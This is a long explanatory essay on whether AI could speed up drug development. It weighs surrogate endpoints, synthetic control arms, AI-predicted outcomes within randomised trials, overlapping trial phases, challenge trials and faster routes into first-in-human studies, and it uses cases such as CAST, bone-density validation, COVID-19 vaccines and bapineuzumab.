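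In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi suggest how regulators could use such predictions. Regulators would state what uncertainty each required test is meant to resolve, and accept a model or a smaller study that could resolve it just as well. This already happens with biosimilars, near copies of complex drugs made by living cells. Laboratory instruments can compare the copy with the original so closely that another trial of its benefit may add little. Epstein and Niazi would still require a full trial for an Alzheimer's drug with a target untested in people, even if an AI model predicted with high confidence that it would work.

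## Can trials use earlier signs of benefit or fewer patients?

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked regulators to set standards now for accepting AI methods in place of some of today's tests. He expects simulation or analysis to replace many slow and expensive steps, and he wants companies to be able to use each method as soon as it works. The essay names six kinds of method, which would remove different parts of drug testing:

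| Method | What it could remove |
|---|---|
| Modelling how a drug moves through the body and acts on it | Some small Phase 1 studies, such as those in patients with weak kidneys |
| Toxicity prediction | Tests in a second animal species |
| Dose selection | Some of the dose groups in Phase 2 |
| Biomarker validation | New studies to show that a blood test or scan measures something useful |
| Synthetic control arms | Some or all of the patients in the comparison group |
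| Surrogate endpoints | The wait for a clinical endpoint, and most of the patients |

The first four would save relatively little time. In the Phase 2 trial of the osteoporosis pill, researchers might divide 200 women into five groups of 40, four taking different doses and one taking a placebo. If an AI narrowed the four doses to two, the trial would need only 120 women, but each would still take the pill or placebo for a year.

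Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, want regulators to check such models against patient outcomes, not just against other models. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the European Union, published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development. The principles are general and don't specify how accurate a model must be before it can replace a particular test.

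### Why surrogates save so much

Suppose 5% of patients with high blood pressure would have a stroke within five years, and a drug lowers this to 3.5%. By the sample-size formula, a trial that counted strokes would need about 2,800 patients per group. If researchers measured blood pressure instead, they could use the version of the formula for measurements:

patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread between patients ÷ effect of the drug)²

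If patients' readings typically vary by 15 points and the drug lowers them by 10, the trial needs 2 × 7.84 × 1.5² ≈ 35 patients per group. It needs so few because every patient provides a useful reading, while only about one in 20 has a stroke. The trial could also finish in a couple of months instead of five years.

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition of a surrogate. They looked for a published trial that gave a good example of telling participants that its main outcome was a surrogate, but found none.

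### When a surrogate misleads

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, a paper on kidney disease, ranks three kinds of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a plausible biological reason to expect a link with the clinical endpoint. The next is evidence that patients with better surrogate readings also tend to do better. The strongest comes from comparing randomised trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also do more for the clinical endpoint.

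A correlation across patients between an early sign and a later outcome doesn't show that changing the sign would change the outcome, because something else may cause both. People with tobacco-stained fingers get more lung cancer, but cleaning their fingers would not protect them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so many doctors assumed the drugs would save lives.

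CAST enrolled patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review. Researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed their extra beats, so by the surrogate measure it had already worked in everyone who would receive it.

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, so about one extra patient died for every 21 treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

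An AI that studied medical records from before the trial would have found a strong link between extra beats and death, because the link was real. It could have compared patients who were taking the drugs with those who weren't, but the comparison would have been unreliable because doctors had chosen who got the drugs. Amodei suggests validating biomarkers by analysing large datasets, but for a surrogate this depends on what the dataset contains. A million more patient records would mostly strengthen the evidence that the surrogate and the outcome are correlated across patients, while the strongest kind of evidence requires results from many randomised trials.

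Slides from the University of Washington list four reasons why surrogates fail:

- The surrogate does not cause the clinical outcome. HDL cholesterol appears to be an example.
- The disease does harm in several ways, and the drug affects only the one that the surrogate reflects.
- The drug helps in a way that the surrogate does not reflect, so a good drug looks useless.
- The drug has other effects, unrelated to the way the disease does harm.

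The CAST drugs probably failed for the last reason, by triggering new and dangerous rhythms in damaged hearts.

Blood pressure is a much better surrogate. Several unrelated kinds of drug lower it, and many large trials have found that they also prevent strokes. Statisticians measure how well a surrogate predicts clinical benefit with R², the share of the variation in benefit between trials that the effect on the surrogate accounts for. A common benchmark for a strong surrogate is 0.65, but the R² for diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings) and stroke is only 0.58, according to IFP's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*.

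### Twelve years to validate bone density

IFP writes mainly about bone density, which doctors have measured routinely since the 1980s. Companies used it as a surrogate for fractures in early osteoporosis trials, but it lost favour after a trial in which fluoride made patients' bones denser without preventing fractures. Fluoride changes the mineral in bone, which also makes it more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies had to count fractures in their trials.

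In 2013 a group of academics set out to show that bone density was a good surrogate for fractures in trials of other drugs. They needed no new patients, because companies had already measured both density and fractures in dozens of trials. But the data were scattered among many companies and universities, and some had changed owners in mergers. The academics had to trace each dataset and negotiate for it alongside their normal jobs. They raised about $2 million, less than 1% of the cost of one fracture trial.

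The team had assembled and analysed the data by 2018. The collection covers 52 randomised trials and more than 160,000 patients, according to University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*. R² exceeded 0.65 for spinal fractures and for non-spinal fractures as a whole. Hip fractures were too rare for such a clear result, so the team instead estimated that a drug should significantly reduce them if it raises hip density by at least 3.18% more than placebo.

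The group first applied to the FDA in 2018, and the agency accepted the surrogate in December 2025. Statistical analysis took up little of the 12 years, so speeding it up would have helped little. An AI might have traced the owners of the data and drafted the contracts, but the companies would still have had to agree to them. AI might also help FDA staff check an application faster, though IFP blames much of the delay on an untested and opaque process, which no other surrogate has completed.

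IFP estimates that trials using bone density could enrol 500 to 1,000 patients, last less than 18 months and cost under $100 million. The time estimate now looks too low, because the FDA accepted a 24-month measure. The estimate of patient numbers has more support. In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random samples of patients from finished trials to imitate smaller ones. With more than 500 patients, at least 90% of the imitation trials gave the right answer about hip fractures, although only three original trials had the data to test this. For spinal fractures, the method was as accurate in nine of 11 trials.

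A 500-patient trial would still reveal little about rarer harms, such as the strokes that odanacatib caused, because only about 250 patients would take the drug.

Cheaper trials should also attract more investment. The 2015 study of cancer research that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted quick surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours.

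IFP regards fluoride as an exception, because nearly all other osteoporosis drugs work through the cells that build and remove bone. It also says that companies now have to show in animals that denser bone is stronger. This is reassuring for familiar kinds of drug, but Amodei expects AI to create entirely new forms of treatment, and a surrogate validated on older drugs may not work for one that changes bone in a new way.

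### Cancer drugs approved on a surrogate

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can get this approval by showing that its drug affects a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, a lower standard than bone density had to meet. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial.

AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff of all the cancer drugs that received this kind of approval from 2013 to 2023. There were 59 drugs, with 129 approved uses between them. For 46 of these uses, at least five years had passed since approval:

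| Outcome | Number of the 46 uses |
|---|---|
| Showed clinical benefit | 20 (43%) |
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Confirmatory trial still running | 7 (15%) |

The ASCO Post's *Study finds fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs show benefit* defines clinical benefit as longer survival or better quality of life. By that definition, at least nine uses of cancer drugs gained regular approval without showing clinical benefit. The FDA often based these approvals on how long patients lived before their cancer grew, and sometimes only on whether tumours shrank.

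The other 26 uses may still help patients. Some trials had not finished, and a real survival benefit can be hard to detect if control patients later switch to another effective treatment. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers a longer period, 1992 to 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 found longer survival. But on a European scale that also considers quality of life and side effects, 46 of the 98 trials that could be scored showed a high clinical benefit.

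Early approval has also helped many patients. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that were given early approval from 2012 to 2020. They estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, received the drugs before regular approval or withdrawal. These patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total, an average of five months each. But three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and more than half of the patients received drugs that had not been shown to lengthen life.

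This uneven record gives some support to Amodei. If AI produced many more drugs as good as those three, approving them on early evidence would save many lives. Early approval would do less good if AI mainly produced drugs like the rest.

### Synthetic control arms

A synthetic control arm reduces the number of patients a company must recruit. Researchers compare the treated patients with patients in earlier trials or medical records, or with an AI's prediction of how the treated patients would have done without the drug.

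Using records of past patients in place of a control group could greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose an ordinary trial needs 200 treated patients and 200 controls. If researchers already have records of many thousands of comparable untreated patients, chance variation in the control group's average result almost disappears. They can then get the same precision from 100 treated patients, a quarter of the original total.

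The difficulty is finding comparable patients. Suppose people with a brain disease lose an average of three points a year on a scale of ability, but those fit enough to volunteer for an operation would lose only two without it. If researchers compared these volunteers with patients in general, a useless operation would appear to slow the disease by a third. Recruiting more patients would not remove this bias, but it would make researchers more confident in the wrong result.

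Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing controls who match the treated patients in age, symptoms and other recorded characteristics, but they can't match people on unrecorded ones. An AI has the same limitation, as Maddy Parsons of King's College London points out in Clinical Leader's *Before AI Can Transform Clinical Trials, It Needs More Patient Data*.

This approach can be uncertain, as the FDA's handling of AMT-130 shows. AMT-130 is a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, and surgeons deliver it directly into the brain. In 2024 the FDA agreed that its developer, uniQure, could apply for approval by comparing treated patients with untreated people. In November 2025 the agency changed its mind and asked for a trial in which some patients would have sham surgery, according to BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion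 around external controls*.

Bell (2026) reports in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* that the FDA reversed itself again in 2026 after two senior officials left. uniQure's application for its Huntington's gene therapy compares three years of results with those of matched patients from a registry. In late September the therapy missed its main goal at four years, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). The FDA nevertheless accepted the application for review on 2 November and expects to decide by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

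BioSpace lists other companies that had trouble with external controls. The FDA rejected Biohaven's drug for a rare movement disorder, citing possible bias and unmeasured differences between the groups. It also told REGENXBIO that its external controls were not comparable with its patients. A former FDA official told BioSpace that the agency can't make a final decision on an external control group until it reviews the application. A company may therefore spend years on a trial with external controls and then have to run a randomised one anyway. Clear standards of the kind Amodei proposes would reduce this risk.

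The FDA's general position has been more consistent than these decisions. Its guidance on rare diseases says that external controls are mainly suitable when a drug's effect is "large and self evident" or the normal course of the disease is well understood, according to Schneider (2024), in *FDA issues final guidance on rare disease drug development*. In 2026 the agency went further for treatments made for very few patients, issuing draft guidance that would allow approval after a single trial, probably with external controls (Clinical Leader, 2026). The EMA also treats randomised trials as the standard. In a 2024 paper on trials without a control group, it asked companies to justify leaving one out.

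These positions leave some room for the very effective drugs Amodei describes. Even if hidden differences accounted for a third of the apparent benefit, a drug that appeared to stop 90% of the decline would still clearly work.

### Predictions within a randomised trial

AI predictions are much safer to use when researchers keep a randomised control group. Before treatment begins, an AI uses each patient's age, test scores and scans to predict how much that patient would decline without the drug. Researchers then adjust for these predictions when they compare the two groups at the end of the trial. Much of the difference between patients was predictable from the start, and removing it makes the drug's effect easier to see.

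The saving depends on r, the correlation between the predicted and actual results:

patients needed with predictions = patients needed without them × (1 − r²)

A 400-patient trial could shrink to 336 patients with an r of 0.4, or to 144 with an r of 0.8. Poor predictions barely reduce the number of patients needed, but they don't favour either group, because patients are assigned to the drug at random. The main danger is that a company will expect better predictions than it gets and recruit too few patients to detect a real benefit.

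The AI company Unlearn and the drug maker AbbVie used a finished Alzheimer's trial of about 450 people to estimate how many fewer patients it could have enrolled. The correlations between predicted and actual outcomes were 0.30 to 0.39, so the trial could have had 9–15% fewer patients, or roughly 40 to 70. If the whole reduction had come from the control group, that group could have been 17–26% smaller. This would have been useful, but the remaining patients would still have needed nearly two years of treatment.

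Regulators accept this method more readily than synthetic controls. In 2022 the EMA endorsed Unlearn's procedure for Phase 2 and 3 trials whose main outcome is a measurement, such as a memory score. In 2023 guidance, the FDA also allows companies to adjust for characteristics recorded before treatment, and encourages this when those characteristics predict the outcome.

The method reduces the number of patients needed far less when the outcome is rare. Suppose half the women in a trial have a 1% risk of breaking a hip and the other half have a 3% risk. Even if an AI knew every woman's risk exactly, r² would be only about 0.005, because chance largely decides which women fall. The trial could therefore enroll only about 0.5% fewer women.

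The company could instead use the AI to choose whom to enrol. For a drug that prevents 40% of hip fractures, a trial in both kinds of women needs about 3,900 per group. If the company enrolled only women with a 3% risk, it would need about 2,550 per group. But it would have to screen about twice as many women as it enrolled, and doctors would know less about how well the drug worked in women at lower risk.

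### New surrogates and the problem of ageing

An AI might save more time by discovering new surrogates. But to validate one, researchers need trials that measured both the surrogate and the clinical endpoint, and such trials can take years. IFP suggests that validating a newly discovered marker could take several decades, since validating bone density took 12 years even though all the data already existed.

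Stored samples could shorten the wait to test a new marker. If researchers froze blood from patients in an old trial, an AI could propose a marker today, and a laboratory could measure it in samples from people whose later health is already known. This works only if the samples contain the marker and have survived storage.

The number of trials is another limit. An AI might test 1,000 possible markers against the results of ten trials. Even if all the markers were useless and unrelated to one another, the best would typically beat the 0.65 benchmark by luck, with an R² above 0.75. Adding patients to each trial would not solve this, because each trial provides only one comparison between an effect on the marker and an effect on health. Researchers would need to confirm the best marker in other trials.

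Amodei considers new surrogates particularly important for ageing, where they are also hardest to validate. Nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in people, so researchers have no successful trials to check a marker against.

The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. They predict illness and death fairly well, but extra heartbeats also predicted death, and the drugs that suppressed them in CAST increased deaths. In the CALERIE trial, about 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. One clock indicated that the diet had slowed ageing by 2–3%, while two others showed no effect. The trial was far too short to show whether the diet lengthened participants' lives, so it could not establish which clock, if any, was accurate.

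Researchers could begin with drugs that already lengthen some people's lives, such as those that lower blood pressure or cholesterol. If suitable blood samples remain from old trials, an AI could check whether the drugs that prevented more deaths also slowed the clocks more. But these drugs mainly protect the heart and blood vessels, and a clock that tracked their benefits might not predict the benefits of a drug that also prevented cancer and dementia.

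New trials could count several diseases of old age instead of waiting for deaths. Researchers have proposed one for the diabetes drug metformin that would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years. Ten such trials of different drugs could run at the same time, so they wouldn't have to take much longer than one. But they could validate an ageing clock only if some of the drugs worked better than others. Trials of the first drug to slow ageing would probably have to show that it prevents disease or death, and trials of later drugs might then be able to use a faster measure.

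## Could human trials, including the large late ones, start earlier?

Moderna gave its COVID-19 vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised it nine months later. Most medicines take eight to ten years to go from first human dose to authorisation, partly because companies wait for the results of one trial before they start the next. Proposals for saving time include skipping, combining or overlapping phases, selling a drug before the last phase ends, and making the first human trials easier to start. Most of these changes would speed up good drugs but also expose more people to bad ones.

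### Why trials come in stages

Researchers test a drug in stages so that, until they know more about it, few people take it and the company spends little. The first volunteers take low doses because a starting dose can be too high, as it was in the TGN1412 trial. Phase 2 then stops most weak drugs before they reach a large trial.

Chancellor's success rates show how much this saves. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase 2, 28 pass, and about 15 of those 28 also pass Phase 3. Suppose each Phase 2 trial costs $13 million and gives the drug to 150 people, while each Phase 3 trial costs $100 million and gives it to 1,000.

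| For 100 drugs | Phase 2, then Phase 3 | Straight to Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Large trials needed | 28 | 100 |
| Total cost | $4.1 billion | $10 billion |
| People who take a drug that fails | About 26,000 | 85,000 |
| Successful drugs | 15 | 15 at most |

Without Phase 2, the successful drugs would reach patients about two and a half years sooner, but more than three times as many people would take a drug that failed.

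### When is it worth starting Phase 3 early?

The best choice for a single drug depends on how likely the drug is to work. Suppose Phase 2 takes 30 months and, as in the first example, passes every drug that works and stops 85% of those that don't. Preparing for Phase 3 takes another six months and $10 million of Phase 3's $100 million budget. If the drug works, each month of earlier sales is worth $2 million. The company can wait for the Phase 2 results, prepare for Phase 3 while Phase 2 is still running, or skip Phase 2.

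| Chance that the drug works | Preparing early: average months gained and money wasted | Skipping Phase 2: average months gained and extra cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.9 months, $7 million | 4.5 months, $59 million | Wait |
| 50% | 3 months, $4 million | 15 months, $30 million | Prepare early |
| 90% | 5.4 months, $1 million | 27 months, saves $5 million | Skip Phase 2 |

At 90%, skipping Phase 2 even saves money, because Phase 2 would rarely stop the drug. With these numbers, the company should run Phase 2 first if the chance is below about 40% and skip it if the chance is much above 50%. If it skips Phase 2 and the drug fails, it will have spent $100 million and given the drug to 1,000 people. With Phase 2, it would usually have stopped after spending $13 million and giving the drug to 150 people.

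The table leaves out a major use of Phase 2, finding the right dose. If the drug would earn $2 million a month for ten years, it is worth $240 million, and skipping Phase 2 to reach the market 30 months sooner adds $60 million. But if the company had a one-in-three chance of guessing the dose wrong and losing the drug, the average loss would be $80 million. Skipping Phase 2 would then be a mistake even if the drug were certain to work at the right dose.

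Whether to prepare early depends as much on the value of saving a month as on confidence in the drug. In a pandemic, a month could be worth billions of dollars, so it would make sense to prepare early even for a vaccine with only a 15% chance of working.

### Going straight to Phase 3 after simulated trials

In the Jabberwocking post *AI will soon design and test drugs for us*, the blogger Kevin Drum predicted that AI would understand human physiology well enough to run virtual clinical trials. Any drug that passed would go straight to Phase 3 "just to be 100% sure", and the whole process would take a couple of years. Drum thought this might be possible within four or five years.

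Many of Drum's readers pointed to the lack of human data, and one added that an AI might learn how an average body works but would miss differences between people. Another suggested that the AI should first have to predict the bad reactions people have had to existing drugs. A third expected the FDA to run virtual trials alongside real ones for at least a decade before letting companies skip anything.

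Such a parallel test would show how often the AI was right. Suppose it correctly identified 90% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't. Of 100 drugs entering Phase 2, it would select about 22, of which 13 or 14 would work. A selected drug would therefore have about a 61% chance of working, compared with 15% for all drugs entering Phase 2. To raise that chance to 90%, the AI would have to be right about 98% of the time for both kinds of drug.

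A company can also be more confident in a drug before Phase 2 if several approved drugs already work in the same way, or if human genetics supports its target. Drugs with such evidence are the best candidates for a shorter route. A completely new kind of drug, which powerful AI might be especially good at inventing, usually has the least of it.

### Joining the phases

Companies use the gaps between trial phases to study the results and decide how to continue, according to AgencyIQ's *What we know about Makary’s emerging proposal for ‘continuous trial’ reforms*. Marty Makary, who led the FDA until 2026, wanted to cut most of this time by running "continuous" trials across all phases.

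As a first step, the FDA announced in April 2026 that it would receive agreed measures of safety and benefit from two cancer trials while they were still running. AstraZeneca's Phase 2 trial tests a treatment for mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen's early trial tests one for a form of lung cancer. AstraZeneca had already sent usable data, while Amgen was still choosing hospitals. The BMJ's *US pushes real time clinical trials to eliminate “dead time” in approvals* reports that AI will help send the data and that the aim is to save months between phases.

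If a company had two six-month pauses, removing both would save a year, but the FDA can remove only the time companies spend waiting for the agency. A small company may also need the time to raise money for the next trial. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* supports faster trials in general but warns that sending data can't replace meetings between companies and FDA scientists.

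Looking at results early also makes it easier to mistake luck for benefit. If researchers test a useless drug for benefit five times during a trial, each time accepting a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one false success is about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, but researchers have to agree on the rules in advance.

Merck's cancer drug pembrolizumab, sold as Keytruda, shows how well a combined trial can work. In 2011 Merck began a Phase 1 trial, expecting to enrol only a few dozen patients. When tumours shrank in some people with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, Merck added more groups to the same trial instead of starting new ones. The trial eventually treated more than 1,200 people. The FDA approved the drug for melanoma in September 2014, less than four years after the first patient took it, because tumours had shrunk in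 about a quarter of patients who had run out of good options. In a later randomised trial, patients given pembrolizumab lived longer than those given an older drug.

The main objection to such trials is that they can outgrow their original safeguards. An ethics committee that approved a trial in 30 people may end up overseeing one in 1,000, and patients may join after reading a consent form that does not mention the latest side effects. An independent committee with the power to stop the trial can reduce this risk by reviewing the data regularly, and doctors can ask patients for consent again when important new information appears. Merck also had good reason to expand its trial because the first melanoma patients responded so well, and it would have had much less reason to do so with a weaker drug.

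### How COVID-19 vaccines overlapped the phases

The makers of the first COVID-19 vaccines kept all three phases but ran many steps at the same time. Moderna began Phase 1 while scientists were still testing how well the vaccine protected animals. It started its large trial in July 2020, while its 600-person Phase 2 trial was still running. Pfizer and BioNTech used a single plan for all three phases in the United States, and the first 360 people in the large trial served as the Phase 2 group. Regulators reviewed data as it came in, and manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

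| | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer | 16 March 2020 | 23 April 2020 |
| Start of large trial | 27 July | 27 July |
| People in large trial | About 30,400 | About 43,500 |
| COVID-19 cases on placebo | 185 | 162 |
| COVID-19 cases on vaccine | 11 | 8 |
| Efficacy | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| First US authorisation | 18 December | 11 December |

The two groups in each trial were about the same size, so efficacy is roughly one minus the ratio of cases in the vaccine group to cases in the placebo group. For Moderna, this is 1 − 11 ÷ 185 ≈ 0.94.

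Governments took on much of the financial risk. The US government paid nearly $1 billion to help develop Moderna's vaccine and agreed in August 2020 to buy 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Pfizer refused American money for development and risked about $2 billion of its own, but it had a US order worth $1.95 billion if the vaccine was authorised, and the German government gave BioNTech up to €375 million. Without this support, companies would have had less reason to build production lines for a vaccine that might fail.

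The companies also had good reasons for confidence. Research on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had shown that the spike protein on the virus's surface was a promising target. Other mRNA vaccines had already been tested in small human trials. By the time Moderna began its large trial, its Phase 1 volunteers had produced antibody levels at least similar to those of people who had recovered from COVID-19. So although Moderna gave its vaccine to thousands of people before Phase 2 ended, it already had some human data.

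The speed of the final trials depended on how fast the virus was spreading. Pfizer needed 164 cases for its main analysis and had 170 by mid-November, less than four months after the large trial began. If people had caught the virus at a tenth of that rate, the same trial would have taken about three years, or Pfizer would have needed more than 400,000 volunteers to finish as quickly. Researchers testing a Zika vaccine in 2017 enrolled more than 2,000 people, but the epidemic had faded and there were too few cases to show whether the vaccine worked.

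Some waiting remained even for the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The FDA wanted at least half of the participants to be followed for two months after their last dose, the period when most vaccine side effects appear. The trials, though large, did not reveal the rare heart inflammation that doctors later found, mostly in young men.

Other vaccines failed after similar overlaps. The German company CureVac began a trial in about 40,000 people in December 2020 while its Phase 2 trial was still running. In June 2021 it reported only 48% efficacy, and it later dropped the vaccine. CureVac blamed new variants of the virus, but many scientists suspected that the dose was too low. With a longer Phase 2, the company might have chosen a different dose or design, though a delay at the height of a pandemic could also have done harm.

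### A large trial that started too soon

Drug companies have also started Phase 3 early outside a pandemic. In December 2007, Elan and Wyeth began Phase 3 of bapineuzumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease, after an early look at their Phase 2 data. The full Phase 2 results, seven months later, showed that the drug had missed its main goals in 234 patients and that about one in ten of those who took it had developed swelling in the brain.

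The companies continued because the drug seemed to help patients without a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. But they had not planned to test that group separately, and a company that checks enough groups will usually find one that did better by chance. Two large trials with a total of about 2,400 patients found no benefit, and the companies stopped developing the intravenous drug in 2012. Waiting for the Phase 2 results would have delayed them by only seven months. It would have saved money and spared patients from the large trials only if the companies had then accepted the disappointing result, which they did not do in 2008.

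### Deliberately infecting volunteers

In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed testing COVID-19 vaccines in a human challenge trial. Researchers would vaccinate some volunteers, give others a placebo, and deliberately expose them all to the virus. The campaign group 1Day Sooner recruited tens of thousands of people who said they were willing to take part.

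A challenge trial can be small because many of the unvaccinated volunteers become infected. Suppose 60% of them do, and a vaccine lowers this to 24%. By the sample-size formula, researchers would need about 26 people per group. If only 1% of unvaccinated people caught the disease during an ordinary trial, they would need about 3,020 per group to detect the same proportional benefit. They would also have the challenge trial's result within weeks of exposing the volunteers.

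In a challenge trial of the cholera vaccine Vaxchora, volunteers drank cholera bacteria either ten days or three months after vaccination. The vaccine prevented about 90% of moderate and severe diarrhoea at ten days and 80% at three months. The FDA approved it in 2016, using the challenge trial as the main evidence of benefit. The risk to the volunteers was low because doctors can reliably treat cholera with fluids and antibiotics.

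The risk of deliberately infecting volunteers was harder to justify for COVID-19 in 2020 because there was no reliable treatment and little information about long-term effects. Supporters replied that society already lets people take risks to help others, for example by donating a kidney, and that the volunteers would be young and healthy. But a trial in young adults would not show how well a vaccine protected older people, who were much more likely to die. It also would not reveal rare side effects, so researchers would still have had to give the vaccine to thousands of others to check its safety.

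The first COVID-19 challenge study began in London in March 2021, after several vaccines were already in use. Researchers had needed months to make a suitable supply of the virus and obtain ethical approval. In the study, which did not test a vaccine, they gave the virus to 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 29, and 18 of the 34 they analysed became infected. None became seriously ill, though most of the infected volunteers lost some of their sense of smell and a few still had problems six months later. A challenge trial could save much more time in the next pandemic if researchers prepared in advance, and it would be especially useful for a disease that spreads too slowly for an ordinary trial.

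### Selling a drug before Phase 3 ends

Some proposals would let patients buy a wider range of drugs while the confirmatory trials are still running, as the FDA's accelerated approval already does for some serious diseases. The Promising Pathway Act, a bill Senator Mike Braun introduced in 2021, would have gone further by allowing temporary approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases on early evidence of benefit. Companies would have had to keep collecting data on the patients who took the drugs.

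People with a fatal disease may reasonably accept more uncertainty, since they could die before Phase 3 ends. But once a drug is on sale, fewer patients will join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. The company also has less reason to finish the trial quickly, because a disappointing result could end its sales.

Japan has had such a system for cell and gene therapies since 2014. In 2015 it conditionally approved HeartSheet, a treatment for heart failure made from the patient's own muscle cells, on the basis of a trial in seven people. In 2024 government advisers concluded that the later data had not shown that it worked. For nine years, patients could receive a treatment of unknown value. Because the approval had a time limit, Japan could remove the treatment without proving that it was useless. Removing it would have been harder under ordinary rules.

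### Getting into the first human trial sooner

Small early trials could be easier to speed up because they need few people. Teslo wants the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator. Companies only have to notify the regulator, which can inspect a trial or stop it. Based on informal interviews with industry leaders, Teslo reports that Australian trial sites can start about twice as fast as American ones.

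According to the US health department's plan *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), companies take an average of 380 days from requesting an early meeting with the FDA to submitting their application for a first trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object. Ethics reviews and contracts can add up to 13 more months before the first patient joins. In Australia, trials can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final plan.

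The plan compares some of the slowest American trials with fast Australian ones, so the usual difference is probably smaller. The figures also show that replacing FDA permission with notification would directly save only 30 days. Asking for less data before the first trial and speeding up ethics reviews and contracts would save more. The FDA says in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data needed at this stage. Some now submit more than six months of data on how well a drug keeps, even when the trial is much shorter.

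China has a separate route for trials that doctors initiate. A hospital can start one after its own ethics committee approves it and it files a simple notice, and a company can later use the results when it applies to the drug regulator. Carvykti, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma made from the patient's own immune cells, was first given to people in such a trial. The early results helped its Chinese developer, Legend Biotech, sign a partnership with Johnson & Johnson in 2017. The companies still ran an American trial in 97 patients before the FDA approved the treatment in February 2022.

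HHS acknowledges that the Chinese system involves trade-offs in oversight and quality control. A hospital that hopes to gain money or prestige from a treatment may also judge its risks less carefully. Patients with few options may expect a first trial to help them, even though its main purpose is to learn about the drug.

In June 2026 the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA, published 17 recommendations for early trials in *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States*. They came from a meeting held with the biotechnology industry's trade group, which also paid for the meeting. The recommendations include asking for less evidence when a drug is of a familiar type or the patients are very ill. The FDA might review low-risk trials in 14 days instead of 30, and companies could submit parts of an application as they finish them. A bolder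 proposal would let a few people take low doses based on preliminary animal studies while the formal studies continued.

The foundation also supports the FDA's proposal for an optional notification route for some Phase 1 trials. It notes that Australia's regulator can rely on ethics committees because they have the staff to judge the science as well as the ethics. Many American committees would need more scientific expertise to do the same. Teslo accepts this and would let only accredited committees do these reviews. She would still require FDA permission for high-risk drugs such as new gene therapies.

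A regulator's review can make a trial less safe as well as safer. Participants at the meeting described one case in which the FDA was too cautious and another in which it was not cautious enough. In the first, a finding in a single animal led the FDA to cap the dose at a tenth of the level that had caused no harm in animals. In the second, the FDA told a company to start children on a higher dose than the company had proposed. The second and third groups of children developed reversible side effects, and the programme stopped for nearly a year.

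Another warning comes from a Phase 1 trial of the painkiller BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France. In January 2016, one healthy volunteer died and several others had brain injuries. Staff had given the other volunteers in the group another dose the morning after the first man went into hospital. Both the drug regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial, so a second review did not prevent the disaster, but a rule to stop dosing when someone fell seriously ill might have limited it. Reforms could speed up paperwork without weakening such a rule.

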